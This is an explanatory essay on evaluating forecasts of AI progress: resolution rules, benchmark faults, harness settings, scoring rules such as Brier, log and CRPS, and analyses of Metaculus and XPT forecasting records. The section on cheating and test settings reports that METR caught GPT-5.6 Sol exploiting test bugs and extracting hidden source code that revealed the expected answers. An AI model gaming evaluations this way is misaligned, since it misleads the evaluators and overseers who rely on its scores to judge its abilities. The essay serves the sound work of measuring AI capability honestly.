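If the Metaculus wording is read literally, the answer is "no", because no such report appeared. The survey's organisers did not rule on their question. A "no" would penalise people who correctly expected models to become more persuasive but didn't foresee a change in OpenAI's reporting. Annulling the question would give no credit to anyone who did foresee it. Organisers can defend either rule if they state it before people answer. Without such a rule, we can't use the survey's median of 40% to judge whether the forecasters were right.

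Missing data is a common reason questions fail. The expert who checked the sample for Bosse and colleagues thought three of the 100 questions needed annulling, and all three lacked data. A US government shutdown stopped one data series, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the figures needed. The shutdown was bad luck, but the writers could have avoided the other two failures by checking that each source had published the figure before.

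### Cheating and test settings

Even when everyone agrees on the source and the date, the people who run a test may produce several scores. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's 50% time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

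| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress. A forecast of 24 hours for this model would be too high under the standard rule and too low under the other two. It also lies inside both intervals METR gives, so even if everyone agreed on the rule, the data wouldn't establish whether the forecast was too high or too low.

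None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives a model that found the answer key the same credit as one that did the work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator might get different numbers with the same rule. For a forecasting question, the standard rule is the best choice, mainly because METR had adopted it before anyone saw these results.

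The software around a model can matter as much as the treatment of cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. A harness is the program that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and decides how much it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

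| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A forecast of 80% for the best score would be 17 points too high with one harness and 20 points too low with the other. Effort also changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about three points with the Provider Adapter.

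ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's memory features. In July, OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two memory settings turned on. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but it pointed to a specific problem with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

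News reports can compare scores from different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. A forecast of the size of the jump would therefore be scored differently using press reports than using ARC Prize's own table.

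Forecasters should also check what the score measures. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but scores depend on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The question "When will AI match people on ARC-AGI-3?" could therefore refer to a score of 48% or one close to 100%.

### Faulty problems in the benchmark

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes that people find only after forecasters have answered. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentions.

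A system that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 88% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 80.9%. More than half of that seven-point miss lies above 83.6%, a score that a system could hardly exceed honestly. The forecasters couldn't have known this, since the audit came out in February 2026. It would be unfair to conclude from the miss that they had overestimated how well AI would write software.

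The audit doesn't show that they were right, either, because a second fault raises scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce solutions or exact problem text for some tasks, so those tasks had been in their training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Nobody knows how far the two faults cancel out. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

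FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Anyone who had already made a forecast for the end of 2026 now needs to know which version counts.

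Evaluators should check successful forecasts in the same way, because looking for faults only after a miss makes forecasters' records look better than they are. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast of 40% nearly matched the result of 40.7%, but that result came from the problems before their errors were corrected. If some of those errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, the systems were better than their scores and the forecast was too low.

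### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose an employer wants to know: "Will AI be able to do a day's programming by the end of 2027?" Two people could agree on every fact and still give different answers, because the employer hasn't said how long a day is, how often the AI has to succeed or who decides. A version that people can resolve is:

*By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, will METR have published an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for any AI system?*

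The question also needs rules for the cases that are likely to cause disputes:

| Point to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Source | Only METR's own website counts, not press reports or claims by the model's developer. The organiser saves a copy of the page on the closing day. |
| Date | METR must publish the estimate by the deadline. The model's release date doesn't matter, and later revisions don't change the ruling. |
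| Test setting | METR must run its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks with its usual harness. If it gives several figures, the one from its standard method counts. |
| Cheating | Attempts that METR classes as cheating count as failures. |
| Doubtful estimates | The central estimate counts, however wide the interval, unless METR says that it isn't robust. |
| Fallback | If METR replaces its tasks, the replacement counts. If it publishes no time horizons after June 2027 and none has reached eight hours by then, the organiser annuls the question. |

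The saved copy is there because web pages change. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents determine whether a US government page had listed certain grants by a past date. One model looked only at the current page, while another found archived copies from the right period.

A writer can test such rules on an awkward past case. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were for 50% success, but an 80% figure published with the same reservations wouldn't count. Excluding such a figure prevents an argument about cheating. It also means the question could resolve "no" when a system can do a day's programming, only because METR couldn't measure it well.

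### What precision costs

The employer wanted to know about AI, but the new question also depends on whether METR publishes an estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some system will reach eight hours by the deadline, and an 80% chance that METR would then publish an estimate it considers robust. Her answer should be 56%. Quoting that as her view of what AI will be able to do would repeat the mistake the Forecasting Research Institute made with its 23%.

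The new question also omits the messier parts of a programmer's day, so an AI system could pass METR's threshold and still leave the employer with hours of corrections. Writers of forecasting questions often accept such omissions so that a question can be resolved clearly. Bosse and colleagues list unambiguous resolution as a primary aim and usefulness for a decision as a secondary one.

titotal suggests asking the plain question next to the one that organisers can score. The employer could also ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, she will be able to give an AI system a typical day's programming and use the result without redoing it. Nobody could grade the answers strictly. But if forecasters give 56% to the METR question and 25% to the plain one, she knows that a "yes" from METR wouldn't be enough reason to change how she hires.

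## Scoring a record

After setting aside the faulty questions, an evaluator can score a forecasting record by giving each forecast a penalty based on its distance from the answer and averaging the penalties. The choice of penalty can change which forecaster ranks first, and a good average may come from easy questions or one lucky guess about where AI was heading.

### The formulas

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The Brier score is the squared difference:

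Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual answer:

log score = −ln(p) if yes, −ln(1 − p) if no

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% gives 0.69. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. Some sites drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.

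Both rules are proper. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but says p, her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if she says what she believes. The second is the penalty she expects even then, because she is unsure of the answer. Some organisers only count how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. Someone who believes 60% can then say 100% without penalty, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using this count as the main measure.

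For a question with a numerical answer, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. The second term is 1 if the actual result y is x or less, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a benchmark score of 40, a 50% chance to 50 and a 25% chance to 60, and the result is 60. Between 40 and 50, F is 0.25 and the second term is 0, which adds 0.25² × 10 = 0.625. Between 50 and 60, F is 0.75 and the second term is still 0, which adds 0.75² × 10 = 5.625. The CRPS is the sum, 6.25 points.

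Someone who had said "exactly 50" would score 10, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the result. If the result had been 50, the single number would have scored 0 and the spread-out forecast 1.25. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the CRPS is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or less?", added up over every possible x.

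The log score also works for numbers, but it uses only the height of the forecast curve at the actual result. Unlike the CRPS, it gives a forecaster no credit for probability she put just beside that result.

### Rare events

The two yes-or-no rules differ most when something unlikely happens. These are the scores for the probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% that superforecasters and domain experts gave to the Olympiad gold:

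| | Said 2.3% | Said 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happened | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score, had it not happened | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Log score, event happened | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Log score, had it not happened | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The two forecasts look about equally bad on the Brier scale, since both score near the maximum of 1. Their log scores are further apart because the difference depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%. This contrast between the scoring rules grows as the probabilities get smaller. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 1 in 100,000 have Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but log scores of 4.6 and 11.5.

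Over many questions, the two rules can even rank the same people differently. Suppose one of ten unlikely events happens. Ann gave each of them 1% and Ben gave each of them 25%:

| | Ann (1%) | Ben (25%) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.098 | 0.113 | Ann |
| Average log score | 0.47 | 0.40 | Ben |

The events happened 10% of the time. Ann was 9 percentage points too low and Ben was 15 points too high, so she was closer in points. But he was closer as a ratio, since he was too high by a factor of two and a half and she was too low by a factor of ten. Collecting more questions wouldn't settle which of them is better, because proper scoring rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. An evaluator should choose the rule before she sees which forecaster scores better under it.

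*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If an AI accident has a 2% chance of happening this year, a forecast of 0% will on average score better than a forecast of 5%, even though the 5% forecast is far more useful to an organisation deciding whether to prepare. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) therefore favours the log score when decisions depend on rare events with large consequences.

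The log score has its own weakness, since one wrong ruling can dominate a record. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to an event that doesn't happen, and the organiser mistakenly marks it as having happened, she loses 6.9, the same penalty as for ten answers of 50%. Paleka and colleagues show that if a share e of all rulings are reversed and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, she does best by keeping her forecasts between 2e / (1 + 2e) and 100% minus that figure. The hand check of AI-written questions described earlier found 2 reversed rulings in 100, which puts the lower limit at about 3.8%. Under those assumptions, a log score partly rewards forecasters for allowing for the organiser's mistakes. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores together with a check of calibration.

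### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts near chance?

In March 2023 a critic noticed that the Metaculus community had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, according to the site's public track record. Anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%, so the critic described the forecasts as close to random. Across all subjects, the community's score was 0.126.

Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Its staff collected all the resolved questions in four AI categories, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 were numerical. They scored the community's median and the site's own weighted forecast, which also moves the result towards 0% or 100% to offset excessive caution:

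| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's own forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecaster who knows nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who knows nothing says 50%. On a numerical question, she spreads her probability evenly over the range the question allows. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 so it could average the scores.

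Metaculus mainly argues that a score near 0.25 doesn't imply ignorance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. If most questions are that uncertain, nobody can score much better. The staff also simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming that each event's true probability was exactly the community's average forecast. Even then, the community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

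The simulation is evidence against poor calibration, but the critic's complaint was that the forecasts contained little information, which can be true even of perfectly calibrated forecasts. A score of 0.207 shows that the community was mostly unsure. The simulation shows that this uncertainty may have been justified, but not whether better-informed people could have been more certain.

Always answering 50% is also easy to beat. In the critic's smaller sample, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". Answering 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, though no one could have known the exact share in advance.

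The small number of questions also matters. Serafini and colleagues recommend giving an interval for the difference between two scores, and accepting that the data may not favour either forecaster. Metaculus gave no such interval for its yes-or-no questions, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If the forecasts were calibrated and the 64 questions independent, the community's lead of 0.043 over the 50% rule has a standard error of up to 0.024. A lead of about 1.8 standard errors is some evidence of skill, but it could be luck. "Near chance" is too harsh for a score of 0.207, and Metaculus was too confident when it called a chance result "untenable".

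The case for the numerical forecasts is much stronger. The community's CRPS was 44% below that of the even spread. When the staff repeatedly resampled the 88 questions, the community did as badly as the even spread in less than 0.1% of the samples. But the even spread is easy to beat, because it gives the same weight to a benchmark score falling by half as to its rising slightly, which no informed person would do. A forecast of no change or of a continued trend would be a harder test, and the reply doesn't include one.

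Metaculus employees wrote the reply. Other people can download the forecasts from the site and check them, but when a reader asked for the code, its author offered to send it privately or tidy it up for release.

### How to test for a lean

Brier scores and the CRPS measure how large the errors were, but not whether the forecasts were too low or too high. An evaluator can find the direction by checking where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance to a benchmark score of 45 or less, and the score was 45, the result is at position 0.7. A result at the forecaster's median is at 0.5.

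If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. Plotting them as a bar chart shows what kind of fault there is:

| Positions of the results | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread | None visible |
| Mostly near 1 | Forecasts too low |
| Mostly near 0 | Forecasts too high |
| Bunched at both ends | Intervals too narrow |
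| Bunched in the middle | Intervals too wide |

Some benchmarks measure errors, so a lower number means more progress. The evaluator must first reverse the positions for these benchmarks, so that a higher position means more progress on every question, and then pool them with the rest.

A short record can't show much. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 5.5% chance of seeing eight or more of ten independent results land above their medians. The chart's appearance also depends on how many bars it has. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, recommends using more bars only as the number of results grows. With 30 results and ten bars, each bar should hold about three, but some will hold one or six by luck.

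In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) advise against formal tests of evenness in most practical settings, because forecasts are often correlated and such tests usually assume they aren't. They also point out that forecasts can be badly calibrated even when the positions are evenly spread.

### What the test found for AI questions

The charity Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) shows where each result fell within Metaculus's forecast when the question closed.

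Prieto found no lean over all 69 questions. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of results below each position in the forecasts and the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. With 69 independent results, the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test could therefore have missed a lean in which only 36% of results fell below Metaculus's medians, instead of 50%.

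The even spread also hid opposite errors. When Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that:

- forecasts of benchmark scores were too low
- forecasts of computing power, such as the speed of the best chips, were too high
- forecasts of the number of papers in various research fields were too high
- forecasts of economic figures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain

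Someone who read only the pooled result would have concluded that the forecasters had no bias to correct.

Prieto doubts this means that AI does better on tests than in the world, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One group concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines don't have the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Later results don't fit the pattern well either, since by the AI Futures Project's account it was revenue that outran the forecasts for 2025.

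When results fell below Metaculus's median forecast, they were more often below the 10th percentile than between it and the median. With calibrated forecasts, four times as many results would fall in that range as below it. The forecasts therefore gave too little probability to slow progress, even though the benchmark forecasts gave too little to fast progress.

Prieto measured accuracy with a log score relative to an even spread of probability, where higher scores are better. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions, and about 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. A Metaculus employee rightly objected that the 70% is hard to interpret. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because an unlikely total comes up the rest of the time. The average score is the better guide.

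A different group of leading forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Their average score on numerical questions was 1.77, and Prieto found no bias in either direction. The set had only 34 resolved questions, 11 of them numerical, which was too few to divide usefully by subject.

### Dillon's earlier finding

Two years before Prieto, Charles Dillon found weak evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters expected progress too soon. He also had 64 resolved questions, but they were a mix of 41 yes-or-no, 16 numerical and 7 date questions.

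The yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether some development would happen by a deadline, gave the clearest sign that forecasters expected too much. The community's median probabilities add up to 17.5 expected developments, but 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5%. When Dillon replaced the median with the more cautious 25th percentile of the forecasters, the chance rose to 25%. He also thought that the questions were probably correlated, in which case the shortfall was more likely than the 2.5% calculated from the medians.

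On the numerical questions, he found no bias in either direction, as eight results were faster than forecast and eight were slower. But 14 of the 16 fell outside the middle half of the community's distribution, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have only a 0.2% chance of missing 14 or more. There is therefore better evidence that the intervals were too narrow than that the forecasts were too fast or too slow.

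Dillon and Prieto can both be right. Half of Dillon's yes-or-no questions ran for 77 days or less, and a development can easily fail to appear in that time because nobody tried it or nobody wrote it up. Dillon noticed several such cases. Prieto's benchmark questions often ran for a year or more, long enough for a new model to change the record. Dillon was also writing in July 2021, before the jump in MATH scores and the release of ChatGPT. Prieto cautions that most of his questions were settled before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so neither analysis is much evidence about forecasts made since.

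The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament were too low on all four AI benchmarks and contests with results so far. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was too low on three benchmarks, too high on one and almost exact on one. In these records, the tendency to underestimate benchmark results was strong in forecasts from 2021 and 2022 and much weaker in those made at the end of 2024.

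### When one advance drives many questions

The 2022 tournament had four AI results: MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad gold and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Systems improved on all four largely because language models became better at reasoning, so a forecaster who didn't expect that would miss all of them. The four results are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

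A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. If n questions have errors of similar size and every pair has correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The denominator is there because errors that move together don't cancel in an average. For four questions with a correlation of 0.7, the effective number is 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps:

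| Questions | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 69 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 1.4 |

Nobody has published the correlation for AI questions, and 0.7 is only an illustration. A much lower figure would still weaken the analyses of Metaculus. If the community's leads over the 50% rule had a correlation of just 0.05 between questions, the 64 yes-or-no questions would provide only as much evidence as about 15 independent ones, and the average lead would fall from 1.8 standard errors to 0.9. Prieto's 69 questions cover several subjects, so their average correlation is probably lower than for benchmarks alone. Correlation is a bigger problem for his finding about benchmarks, because one new model can settle several of those questions at once.

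Results can also share a source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. If two forecasts are resolved using the same organisation's tests, a quirk in those tests affects both.

Correlation also distorts contests. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which someone secretly picks one of two biased coins, each with a 50% chance. One lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. The contestants then forecast a long series of flips:

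| Forecast for every flip | Average log score if the coin favours heads | Average log score if it favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 50% heads | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% heads | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Before any flips, 50% is the honest answer and has the best expected score. But whichever coin it is, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win. In an AI contest, the equivalent of the hidden coin might be whether a new training method works. People who assume it will can fill the top of the leaderboard if they are right, and the bottom if they are wrong. The winner of one general forecasting contest for 2022 said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

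Records from separate years will help with this problem, which more questions from the same year won't solve. Paleka and colleagues recommend several periods that don't overlap, with forecasters starting afresh in each, so that no single event decides the results in all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with organisers tracking accuracy from one tournament to the next.

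The low effective number limits what we can infer about a forecaster's habits, but it doesn't reduce the harm the four misses did to someone who relied on all four forecasts.

### Which questions to count

Average scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these rates has an average Brier score of 0.149. If she learns to predict every rare event perfectly, her average falls to 0.125. If she instead becomes moderately better at the coin flips, cutting her score on them from 0.25 to 0.15, her average falls to 0.099. Perfect prediction of the rare events improves her average less because her Brier score on them was already close to zero. With the log score, the two improvements give similar averages, about 0.35 and 0.34.

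A low average may therefore just mean that the questions were easy. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two naive rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that move slowly. Someone can do well on such questions by expecting nothing new. The remedy is to compare people on the same questions and report each person's lead over a naive rule as well as the raw score.

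Questions that resolve early create a subtler bias. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten achievements a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and two of them happen in 2026. An evaluator who scores all the resolved questions that year will find two forecasts of 30% and two events, so the forecaster will seem to have badly underestimated AI. The other eight questions are missing from the record because they can't resolve "no" until 2030. If one more achievement happens by then, three of the ten will have happened, matching the 30% forecast.

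Dillon had this problem with his date questions. Six of the seven that had resolved did so before the community's median date. When he looked at all 41 date questions, including the open ones, he found 11 that the community had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Only four of the 11 had resolved, which suggests that the forecasters expected events too early, if anything. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring a question only once every possible answer could have been confirmed. Under that rule, the two early successes would not be scored until 2030.

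### When to take the forecast

Most platforms let people change their forecasts until a question closes, so the evaluator has to decide which version to score. Suppose a question about a new benchmark record is open for a year. The forecaster says 20% for eight months. A company then announces a strong model, she moves to 95%, and the record falls:

| Forecast scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.640 |
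| Average over the whole period | 0.427 |
| At closing | 0.003 |

The average weights each forecast by how long it stood. Metaculus used this method in its reply to the critic, while Dillon scored forecasts a quarter of the way through each question and Prieto scored them at closing. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly, even where the questions overlap. The choice of method also affects scores on real records. In March 2023 the community's average score across all subjects was 0.126 over the life of each question, but about 0.092 just before resolution.

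Closing dates can mislead in the other direction. Many questions in Prieto's tournament closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Part of the difference between 0.70 and 2.17 may therefore reflect how far ahead these forecasters had to look. Within the tournament, Prieto found no sign that scores were worse on questions that closed longer before they resolved, but the longer wait could still affect the comparison with the rest of the site.

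An evaluator can avoid most of this by scoring forecasts from as far ahead as the decision requires. If an employer needs a year to change how she hires, the evaluator should score the forecasts that stood a year before the answer was known. Everyone being compared should have made a forecast by that date. Otherwise, those who joined later will get credit for news that the others didn't have.

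## Comparing superforecasters, experts and company leaders

A fair comparison of forecasters requires groups that answered the same questions at the same time. Most published comparisons of superforecasters, experts and company leaders don't meet that condition, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament does, at least for superforecasters and experts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which people refined their own forecasts while working in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments, because they also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

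The two groups continued to disagree about AI. One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming interview problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' final median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38% while the spread of the experts' dates grew by 35%, so the superforecasters seem to have persuaded mainly each other.

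Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By the middle of 2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
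| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the experts gave each one at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The results shared a cause, and if we treat them as one event, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent.

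The experts' column may also depend on very few people. Only nine AI experts gave a date for the system described above, and only five answered another long-run question about AI. If equally few answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' figures a good deal.

### Why the groups tied overall

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The Institute scored experts on the questions in their own fields.

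The tie is less puzzling than it looks, since the four AI results are only about a tenth of the questions. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a big change on all 38 questions and another gives 25%. Big changes then happen on four of them:

| Average Brier score | Always says 5% | Always says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 questions with a big change | 0.903 | 0.563 |
| The other 34 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
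| All 38 | 0.097 | 0.115 |

The cautious forecaster scores better overall, including on the log score, but much worse on the four changes. An organisation that only needs forecasts about those four subjects should hire the other forecaster.

The same arithmetic helps explain why individuals failed to beat "no change" or a continued trend. That doesn't mean they knew nothing, since educated members of the public answered the same questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly where the bottom 3% of participants would be.

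Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference in accuracy between groups. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but they didn't beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Since the trend forecast allows for progress, these results are a stronger reason to avoid elaborate reasoning than to expect no change.

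### Did a habit of expecting little change cause the AI misses?

Superforecasters earn their title mostly on geopolitical questions, where dramatic events rarely happen before the deadline. They may have learned to expect little change, which may have led them to underestimate AI progress.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all four AI questions and both climate questions. Their caution made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. On one climate question, participants forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were also closer on the cost of green hydrogen, by a dollar per kilogram.

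The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts, but "expecting little change" is too strong a description, since someone who expected nothing to happen would not make a forecast 32 times too high.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts Hypermind's entrants in Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest as superforecasters and reports that they underestimated progress by the widest margins. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. The review ranks the forecasts of the Metaculus crowd, who are also generalists, among the best calibrated in that comparison. Samotsvety's forecast for MATH missed despite the group's interest in AI.

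Hadshar collected the arguments that teams in the 2022 tournament wrote about long-run AI questions. Several teams justified late dates by pointing to failed predictions, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. One team described a split between members who extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two and members who took a longer view and thought people had been promising too much from AI for about 75 years. Another team cited Charles Dillon's 2021 analysis as a reason to think Metaculus was too optimistic about technology.

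These teams took their base rate from past predictions about AI, not from past progress on benchmarks. Predictions of human-level AI had been too early for decades, but that record is weak evidence of how quickly scores rise once a company trains a model on the right text. Other teams drew the opposite lesson, noting that researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. One warned that most of its own members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

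Some participants also argued on technical grounds that making models larger would stop working and that AI needed new breakthroughs. Others expected a system to master single tasks long before it could combine them. These doubts could lead a forecaster to give a low number even without a general habit of caution.

Caution may have caused the benchmark misses, but this is still conjecture. The written reasons concern other questions, and they summarise whole teams' views, so we can't tell which arguments came from superforecasters. The superforecasters may instead have known less about the models. The Institute could check in its own data whether the people who expected the least change on nuclear and climate questions also gave the lowest probabilities on MATH. If they did, a general habit of caution would be the likelier explanation.

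### What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk

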